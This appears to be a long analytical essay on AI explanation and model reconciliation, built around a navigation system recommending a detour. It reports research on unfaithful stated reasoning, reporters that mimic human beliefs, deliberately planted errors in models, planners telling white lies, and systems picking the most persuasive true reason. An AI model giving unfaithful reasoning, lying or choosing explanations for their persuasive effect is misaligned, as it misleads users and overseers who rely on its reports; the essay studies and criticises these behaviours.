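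Early probes met one criterion but failed others. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that identified true sentences with high accuracy. Their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to 40–60%. The probes had apparently learned something that only coincided with truth in the original data.

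The most important criterion for explanation is use, meaning whether the system relies on the belief to produce its answer, and researchers can test this by intervening. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a direction in a network's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones, then altered the activity along that direction to see whether the network's answers changed. A similar test for the detour would switch "the bridge is closed" from true to false inside the network. If the system still recommends the detour, the closure wasn't its reason for recommending it.

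A successful test would still produce a less exact belief base than a planner's. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a complete account of a network's decision would be incomprehensible, and that a readable one can only be approximately correct. The guarantees of the logical theory would then apply to the approximation.

### Stated reasoning and actual reasoning

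Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit what influenced the answer, so it may not be a reliable report of their beliefs. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and justified it with arguments that did not mention the pattern. Biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36%.

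Newer systems are trained specifically on long reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may differ for current systems.

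Such reasoning is a problem for model reconciliation even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a language model picks the detour because it came first in a list of routes, then writes that the bridge is closed and that a closed bridge means taking the detour. If the model would affirm both statements in any context, they qualify as a support, because together they entail the recommendation. But the driver would wrongly conclude that the model will send her over the bridge once it reopens.

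### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, described a basic obstacle to training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. The paper examines a proposed "reporter", a component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions about it. People would train the reporter by rewarding the answers they judge correct.

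Two very different reporters could do well in this training. A direct translator outputs what the system's internal state represents, while a human simulator outputs its prediction of what a person looking at the available evidence would believe. Suppose the trainers check answers about the bridge by looking at a traffic camera, while the system also has data from sensors in the road.

| Situation | System's internal state | Trainers believe | Translator | Simulator |
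|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge closed, camera working | closed | closed | "closed" | "closed" |
| bridge open, camera working | open | open | "open" | "open" |
| bridge closed, camera frozen on an old picture | closed | open | "closed" | "open" |

The reporters differ only in the last case. If that case never occurs in training, both receive the same rewards. If it does occur, the trainers mark the translator's true answer as a mistake, so training favours the simulator. The Center considered remedies such as penalising slow or complicated reporters, but found a possible failure case for each.

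Model reconciliation would fail with a simulator because its version of KBa would copy what people already believe. The system would then find nothing to explain in the cases where it knew something they didn't.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without any human judgments. Their method searches a network's activity for a pattern that behaves like truth, for example by giving a statement and its negation opposite values. Herrmann and Levinstein found the method fragile, and argue that too many other properties behave the same way. One is whether most people in the West believe the statement, which is close to what a simulator would report.

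Another approach is to train models whose knowledge researchers already know. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without Bob could often read the right answer when the output was wrong. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. This shows that a network can represent a truth it doesn't state. But the researchers planted the errors and could check every answer, whereas the original problem concerns facts that people can't check.

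### The driver who has crossed the bridge

The system's beliefs may be false even if it reports them perfectly. Suppose the bridge reopened an hour ago, the navigation system relies on yesterday's data, and the driver has just driven across the bridge. Their belief bases are the same as in the original example, but this time her "¬closed" is true. The 2022 update still replaces it with the system's two statements, which entail "detour", so the explanation meets every condition in the definition. It is also monotonic, so nothing else she learns from the system can undo it.

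The planning account gives the same result. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only edits that bring the human's model closer to the system's. When the system's data is outdated, the only such edit that makes the detour optimal removes her true belief about the bridge. Neither theory's definitions refer to the bridge's actual condition, so they don't distinguish this case from the one where the system's data is correct.

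The studies with the search-and-rescue commanders, the truck and the cleaning robot all gave the system the true facts, so they can't show how people respond to a well-constructed explanation of a wrong decision.

### Letting the human correct the system

Chakraborti and colleagues mention in 2017 that the human might negotiate after an explanation, for example to update the robot's model, but they don't say how. In later work, Besch and colleagues' robot arm updates its model when a user objects, and Castagna and colleagues' protocol lets the human win the exchange. Neither project shows how often real users' objections are right.

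A system could also apply existing belief revision rules to itself. The rule of Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari would let it either give up "closed" and plan again, or reject the driver's "¬closed". To choose, the system needs a way to judge her statement.

Probability theory offers one. Suppose the system is 90% sure that the bridge is closed. A driver who has just crossed a bridge might report it open 95% of the time if it is open, and 5% of the time if it is closed, perhaps because she confused it with another. When she says "open", the probability that it is closed becomes

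(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

and the system should give up its belief. A driver who is only assuming that the bridge is open might say so 80% of the time even when it is closed. The same calculation then gives 0.88, and the system should keep its belief and explain the detour. How confidently she speaks makes no difference unless confidence goes along with being right.

Language models do not yet reliably weigh statements like this. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models failed to update probabilities accurately when they didn't reason first. The conversations by Sokol and colleagues show the danger of yielding too easily, since a system that gives in to "trust me, we're friends" would lose true beliefs as well as false ones.

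Luyao Yuan and colleagues tested two-way communication in *In Situ Bidirectional Human-Robot Value Alignment* (2022). Participants commanded a team of robot scouts in a game. The scouts explained their proposals and used the commander's feedback to infer which goals mattered most to her. The results suggest that humans and robots can come to understand each other during a task. But the scouts were inferring the commander's priorities, and the experiment was designed so that she was the authority on those. In the bridge example, the two sides disagree about a fact, and either may be wrong.

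### The case for one-way explanation

Defenders of the one-way assumption can reply that the aim is to explain the system's decision, whether or not the decision is right. The system recommended the detour because its data listed the bridge as closed. That explanation is true even if the bridge is open, and a driver who hears it can see what went wrong. If her objection changed the knowledge base before she heard the reason, it would hide the error that produced the recommendation.

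The reply works if the explanation changes only what the driver believes about the system. Vasileiou and colleagues took this view in their work on dialogue. The 2017 paper by Chakraborti and colleagues already suggests the same view by defining the human model as the human's approximation of the planner's model, although its introduction speaks of people having their own models of the task. On this view, the system needs a second base for the driver's own beliefs about the road, which the dialogue theory lacks, and the explanation does not change the "¬closed" in that base.

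On this reading, however, the explanation gives her no reason to take the detour. Theories that require her to accept the plan as the best one also need her beliefs about the road to change, which requires the system to be right. Vasileiou and colleagues say only that the system believes it is right. A message such as "my data from yesterday show the bridge as closed" avoids the problem because the date lets her judge whether her own evidence is better.

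### Experiments on both sides of the explanation

To find out whether a language model's reported beliefs produce its decisions, researchers could have it recommend routes through simulated towns and state its reasons. They could then change one fact at a time, including facts the reasons don't mention, and see which changes alter the route. The reasons are worth reporting if they predict these effects better than the recommended route alone does, and still do so when the researchers reword the request. In some cases, the people who train the system should see a frozen camera picture while the experimenters know the truth. These cases would have to stay out of training. If a reporter still answered them correctly, that would be evidence that it isn't a human simulator, which reports what people would believe from the picture, at least for facts of that kind.

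An experiment with people could test whether the system's beliefs should prevail. Each participant would see part of the road network directly, and the system would be wrong in half the disagreements. Some participants would receive a one-way explanation, others would receive the same explanation presented as a dated report of the system's data, and the rest could correct the system. Afterwards, the researchers would ask which route is best, whether the bridge is open, and whether the system's data list it as open. If people who had crossed the bridge still believed it was open and could explain why the system chose the detour, the one-way assumption would be harmless. If many stopped believing it was open, explanations should at least include their source and date. Letting people correct the system would be worthwhile if the system gained more true beliefs from sound objections than it lost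 to mistaken ones, with each error weighted by the trouble it causes on the road.

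## Where explanation ends and persuasion begins

If the only goal is to get the driver to take the detour, a frightening story may work better than the facts. An explanation should differ from such a story, but all three formal theories judge an explanation by what follows from the driver's beliefs afterwards, and a good story could change those beliefs just as effectively.

### The same goal for two kinds of dialogue

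The problem is easiest to see in an early version of the dialogue theory. *DR-HAI* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compares its own type of dialogue with three established ones. The table describes three of the four from the perspective of the listener, who starts without the conclusion φ.

| Dialogue | Who starts it | Listener's base at the start | Goal state | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
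| Dialectical reconciliation | the listener | does not entail φ, or entails ¬φ | the listener's base entails φ | the listener understands φ |
| Persuasion | the speaker | entails ¬φ | the listener's base entails φ | the listener accepts φ |
| Information-seeking | the listener | does not entail φ | φ is consistent with the listener's base | the listener gains knowledge of φ |

Reconciliation and persuasion have the same goal state. If the driver starts out believing "¬detour", which both rows allow, they differ only in who speaks first and in the dialogue's purpose, which no formula expresses. Information-seeking has a weaker goal, since φ only has to be compatible with the listener's beliefs. Vasileiou and colleagues stress that they don't want to sway the human into agreement, yet their formal goal requires more of the human's beliefs than information-seeking does.

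The two dialogues differ more in their rules than in their goals. In persuasion protocols of the kind that Henry Prakken surveyed in 2006, the listener can concede φ and the speaker can retract it, but reconciliation has neither move. A persuader can therefore fail, whereas the success theorem guarantees that every finished reconciliation dialogue reaches its goal. Both sides finish by saying "agree to disagree" in the 2023 version and "understand" in the 2024 version. Under the 2023 rules, a driver who has just agreed to disagree about the detour still ends up with a base that entails it.

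Explanation and persuasion would have different goals if the human's belief base held only what she thinks the system believes, but the theory has no second base for her own beliefs.

Researchers have not always kept explanation and persuasion apart in their own wording either. *Towards a Logical Account for Human-Aware Explanation Generation in Model Reconciliation Problems* (Vasileiou, 2023), a research plan, names "personalized and persuasive explanations" as a goal in its abstract. The corresponding passage in the body has "robust and personalized", so "persuasive" may have been a slip, though the definitions do not rule out persuasive explanations.

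### A true conclusion from a false belief

A system can mislead the driver without telling her anything false. In a hypothetical example that is not from the published papers, the driver thinks the town's marathon, which always closes the road to the bridge, is today. In fact, the marathon is next week and the bridge is closed today for another reason, and the system's model includes both facts.

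KBa = {closed, closed → detour, marathon → detour, ¬marathon}
KBh = {marathon}
φ = detour

The smallest addition that makes her base entail "detour" is the rule "marathon → detour". The rule and the conclusion are both true, but she reaches the conclusion from her false belief "marathon". No other single statement would work, because "closed" and "closed → detour" are both needed to entail "detour", and "¬marathon" only removes her false belief.

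| Message | Does her base entail "detour"? | Does it still do so once she learns there is no marathon? |
|---|---|---|
| marathon → detour | yes | no |
| closed, closed → detour | yes | yes |
| closed, closed → detour, ¬marathon | yes | yes |

If she hears on the radio that the marathon is next week, the shortest message leaves her with a rule that no longer applies, and she turns back towards the closed bridge.

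A minimally complete explanation in the planning sense could take this form, since the edit adds a true fact and makes the detour optimal in her model. The 2021 logical definition also permits it. Its accompanying algorithm would avoid it here, because it first deletes "marathon" from the human model, which contradicts "¬marathon" in the system's model. But if the system had no information about the marathon, there would be no contradiction, and the algorithm would send the rule.

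Two stricter requirements exclude the message. A support must entail φ by itself, and every support in this KBa contains both "closed" and "closed → detour". A monotonic explanation must still hold whatever else she learns from the system's model, and this one fails once she learns "¬marathon".

Neither requirement limits how the system chooses among several supports. If the road to the bridge is also icy, and the system's base also contains "icy" and "icy → detour", there are two supports of equal length, both true and both monotonic. The three published cost measures rank them equally. Suppose the planner ruled out the bridge because it was closed and never checked for ice, but drivers respond more strongly to ice warnings. A system that picks the more convincing support will tell the driver about the ice. She takes the detour, but the next day, when the ice has melted, she drives to the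 bridge because she doesn't know it is closed.

The designer could build such a system within the theory, which allows other cost functions. If the cost of a message were the probability that the driver ignores it, the lowest-cost explanation would be the most persuasive one.

### White lies and omissions

A planner could also lie outright if its designers dropped Chakraborti and colleagues' requirement that explanations agree with the system's own model. Kambhampati describes such a lie as moving the human's model towards one other than the system's own. His example is a personal assistant that tells its owner white lies to make her eat healthily.

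A false explanation can be shorter than a true one. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a rescuer in a damaged building whose winding route puzzles a teammate with the old blueprint. Rubble blocks the direct path in several places, and a true explanation has to mention all of them. The rescuer could explain the route in one message by falsely saying that a single door is blocked.

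The researchers asked 147 people online what they thought of such behaviour. Of these, 49 imagined misleading a human teammate, 48 imagined misleading a robot teammate, and 50 judged a robot that misled a human. Everyone rated statements about the behaviour, for example that the lie was fine because it explained the plan more effectively. They rated the statements twice, first as written and then assuming the teammate was likely to find out.

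Overall, more survey respondents approved of white lies than disapproved. Approval was highest, at about 60%, when the deceived teammate was a robot. When the teammate was likely to find out, only lies to a robot still met with approval. Across all the scenarios, which also covered other kinds of manipulation, people tended to be clearly for or against.

This is weak support for lying to people. Each statement's wording gave participants a reason to agree with it, and the situation was imaginary. Participants took the role of liar or onlooker, never the person deceived, and they approved less when they imagined that person learning the truth.

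The survey also offered a better option than the lie, a higher-level explanation that the left and right parts of the building are not connected in the upper half of the map. This is true and just as short, although the rescuer didn't use it to plan the route. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected to it, and more than half approved. People seem to accept reasons that played no part in the decision, as long as the reasons are true. That tolerance would be misplaced in the icy road example, because the driver needs to know what the route depends on.

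A lie that serves one explanation can also damage the next decision. A teammate who wrongly believes the door is blocked may leave the victims behind it until last. Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask more generally how well a system can predict the consequences of its lies. They draw a comparison with medicine, where doctors once deceived patients for their own good. Support for that practice has fallen among both doctors and patients, and placebos stop working when patients learn that doctors hand them out. The philosopher Sissela Bok called this cumulative harm. Similarly, drivers who had once caught a navigation system lying would doubt its next true message.

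*Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness in AI systems, suggests alternatives to lying when the whole truth would be unwelcome or too long. A system can add caveats, or consistently decline to comment on certain subjects so that a refusal reveals nothing. The proposal allows carefully monitored exceptions.

Omission is harder to forbid, because every selective explanation omits something. Sreedharan and colleagues count minimal explanations among possible lies by omission, since they can rely on false beliefs that the system leaves uncorrected. The marathon message does this. "The bridge is closed, and a closed bridge means the detour" also leaves the driver believing in the marathon, but this omission is harmless because the conclusion doesn't depend on the marathon. An omission misleads when knowing what the system left out would make the listener stop believing the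 conclusion or believe it for a different reason.

Systems that learn from users' reactions carry a further risk. In the draft of their survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), Chakraborti and his co-authors point out that without an explicit human model, explanations may stop being true and become whatever users find satisfying. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. If drivers stop complaining when they hear about ice, the system will learn to mention ice whether or not there is any.

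### Reasons for false verdicts

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured how adding reasons to an AI system's false verdicts affects people's beliefs. Each of the 1,192 participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw the AI system's verdict and could change the rating. On average, half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdicts, while others also read reasons written by the language model GPT-3. About half of the participants rated news headlines, and the rest rated trivia.

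| Headlines | Effect of a wrong verdict on belief | Further effect of a reason |
|---|---|---|
| false | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| true | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The reasons made the wrong verdicts over 40% more effective. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking gave participants no clear protection.

The finding in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones do, is less secure. It comes from an unplanned comparison of how far ratings moved after each kind of explanation. If people mostly start out roughly right, their ratings have little room to move towards an honest verdict and much more room to move towards a false one. The larger movement would then be weak evidence that deceptive explanations were more convincing.

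The paper's printed materials also wrongly list "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the reply that the box is bright orange as deceptive, even though flight recorders are orange. The figures in the table come from the headlines, so this item does not affect them, but it raises doubts about how well the researchers checked the trivia.

The deceptive reasons were less effective for false headlines when the reasons were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict wouldn't have followed even if they had been true. Entailment, which the logical theory requires of every support, therefore also makes a false explanation more believable, such as the story about the collapsed bridge, even though it protects the driver from the marathon message.

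### Honest explanations of wrong answers

Most systems that mislead people do so because they are mistaken. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examined this case by having 308 people each answer eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI assistant that was right half the time. The assistant's answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the assistant. The figures in brackets show the change from answers with neither an explanation nor links.

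| The assistant's reply | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| with an explanation | 78.2% (+11.0) | 82.8% (+4.6) |
| with sources | 73.4% (+6.2) | 68.2% (−10.0) |
| with both | 79.9% (+12.7) | 76.9% (−1.3) |

Explanations increased participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. The researchers chose unusually hard questions, which fewer than half of the people in a pilot could answer, so the wrong answers were believable to begin with. The sources were also genuine and mostly accurate. Fake or irrelevant links might instead have made the wrong answers more convincing.

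A quarter of the wrong explanations contained a contradiction, such as population figures that did not fit the answer. Agreement with these was 69.7%, compared with 83.3% for consistent ones. Since the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that people check whether reasons fit together when checking is easy.

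In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. All saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw an explanation written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

None of the explanations made people's decisions noticeably more accurate. People followed the prediction most often when the explanation was neutral, and significantly more often than when they saw the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanations produced no significant increase, perhaps because their exaggerations put people off. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. An explanation can therefore work as persuasion even when its tone is neutral.

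In other recent studies, too, ordinary explanations did little to help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference chance could easily explain. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), participants who said they relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones.

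Results were more encouraging in data analysis, where *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that linked a chatbot's claim to the analysis steps behind it. In one experiment, people tended to judge correct claims more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In another, they tended to judge incorrect claims less accurate. Showing people the code behind a claim worked less well for incorrect claims, presumably because the code was harder to follow. Both the citations and the source links give the reader something to check other than the system's own argument.

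### What makes AI systems persuasive

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied persuasion that did not involve explaining a decision. In four experiments with 6,923 people, participants chatted with an AI system or a human who tried to change their minds. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after the chat. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours.

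The AI systems appear to have been more persuasive because they said more. They wrote 294 words per message and the debaters 54. When the researchers restricted an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect closely (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be perfect prediction). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). These are correlations among 13 groups, and the restriction changed speed and length together, so the exact mechanism is still uncertain.

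People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Researchers cannot distinguish explanation from persuasion by asking people how much they learned or how satisfied they are. If sheer volume persuades, then brevity does more than make explanations easier to absorb, because a system that may send only the two statements its conclusion needs has less power to talk the driver into a mistake. The 556-move dialogue in the simulations also looks less harmless, since a system that answers every objection with new claims might wear the driver down whether or not its answers are good.

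When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline doesn't help a driver at a junction, because she only has to believe the system for a minute.

### Should an explanation convince?

Marusich and colleagues define persuasion, as is usual in psychology and political science, as communication intended to change beliefs, attitudes or behaviour without coercion. Model reconciliation deliberately changes a person's beliefs, so every explanation in these theories counts as persuasion. Defenders of this result can say that explanations should change beliefs. The participants in the truck study corrected their plans because they believed what they were told about the fuel. A driver who hears that the bridge is closed, has no reason to doubt it and still heads for the bridge hasn't understood the message.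 Hackenburg and colleagues add that persuading people by giving them information could leave them better informed, if the information is accurate and they can absorb it.

There is a practical argument as well. If a system is usually right, people do better when it convinces them. In the study of 308 people, an explanation raised correct answers by 11.0 points when the assistant was right and lowered them by 4.6 when it was wrong. With p as the share of questions it gets right, the explanation helps overall if

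11.0p > 4.6(1 − p), that is, p > 0.29

assuming that people would react in the same way to a more or less reliable assistant. Most systems that anyone would use pass that threshold easily.

The objection is that this argument would justify anything that makes people follow a good adviser, including the story about the collapsed bridge. It also doesn't help the driver when the adviser is wrong and she has only her own judgment to catch the mistake. Fluent text is easy to follow and compelling whether or not the system is right, and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* notes that these same qualities may also cause people to rely on an explanation too much.

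Both sides can accept that a good explanation often changes minds, but they disagree about whether that change is a success in itself. The objection that it isn't seems stronger, because the driver needs to know which way to turn at this junction and also when that advice would stop being right. A message chosen only for its effect on her gives her no reliable information about the second.

### Five tests for telling them apart

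The first requirement is truth, which separates the driver's explanation from the collapsed bridge example. The second is sufficiency, meaning that the message entails the conclusion by itself, which rules out the marathon example. A third test is stability, meaning that no further truth would undo the conclusion. Stability is stricter than monotonicity, which only requires that nothing else the system believes would undo the conclusion.

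| Message | True? | Sufficient? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed, and a closed bridge means the detour. | yes | yes | yes |
| A marathon means the detour. (She wrongly thinks there is one.) | yes | no | no |
| The bridge has collapsed, and a collapsed bridge means the detour. | no | yes | no |
| The road is icy, and an icy road means the detour. | yes | yes | yes |
| The bridge is closed, and a closed bridge means the detour. (It reopened an hour ago.) | no | yes | no |

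The message about the icy road passes all of these tests, although the system chose it for its effect. Excluding it requires a further condition, that the message report what actually decided the route. The table also groups an honest mistake about the reopened bridge with the lie about the collapse. Both serve the driver badly, but with the mistake, the system has at least shown her what it relied on, and she can compare that with what she sees.

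Explanation and persuasion are easier to tell apart by what the system does after the driver says no than by whether she is free to say it, since persuasion without coercion also leaves her that freedom. A system that aims at her agreement has failed at that point and has reason to try another argument. A system that aims at her understanding can stop if she can state its reason correctly. The rule for ending the conversation may therefore be better evidence of the system's aim than any single message.

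The last test is whether a method of explanation, judged over many cases, raises belief less when the system is wrong. The weak form of the test allows agreement with wrong answers to rise, as long as it rises less than agreement with right ones. The explanations in the study of 308 people meet this on the raw figures (4.6 for wrong answers against 11.0 for right ones), but the paper reports no significant difference between the two effects, and agreement with wrong answers had less room to rise. The strong form requires that agreement with wrong answers not rise at all, which held for sources but not for explanations alone.

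Even the strong form of the test has counterexamples. A system that told the story about the collapse only when the bridge really was closed would pass, because it would raise belief only when its advice was right, but it would still be lying. An honest explanation can also fail the test if the listener cannot notice the error. A stranger to the town will believe a mistaken report about the bridge, however openly the system gives its source. The test is fair only when the listener has some evidence of her own or a way to check. Used that way, and together with truth and the requirement to report the actual reason, it comes closest to separating explanation from persuasion, because it measures whether the listener's belief depends on the facts or only on the message.

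### Changing only the aim

In the 2023 comparison of dialogues, only the aim clearly distinguished reconciliation from persuasion. An experiment could vary the aim directly. A language model would receive the same facts about a town's roads, including what had decided the recommended route, and be told either to get the driver to take this route or to enable her to predict which route the system would recommend if something changed. Under both instructions, the model could use only statements from the system's records, and the same number of them. Some participants would see only the recommendation. In a third of the cases the records would be out of date, and participants would have seen part of the road network themselves, so that they had a chance of noticing the errors.

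The study by Marusich and colleagues comes closest to this design, but it varied the style of the text and did not test whether people could predict the system's behaviour. In the proposed study, researchers would record whether participants took the recommended route, and then ask them what the system would recommend if the bridge reopened or the ice melted. They would also tell each participant one more true fact, such as the date of the marathon, and see who changed their mind.

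If aiming to persuade and aiming to explain had different effects, participants who received persuasive messages would follow the system about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Those who received explanatory messages would follow it less often when it was wrong, and would predict its behaviour better. If the two groups did not differ on any measure, the restriction to a few statements from the records would be enough to explain the results, and the theory would not need to include the aim. Researchers could test that restriction by giving another group persuasive messages that were free to depart from the records, and fully debriefing them afterwards.
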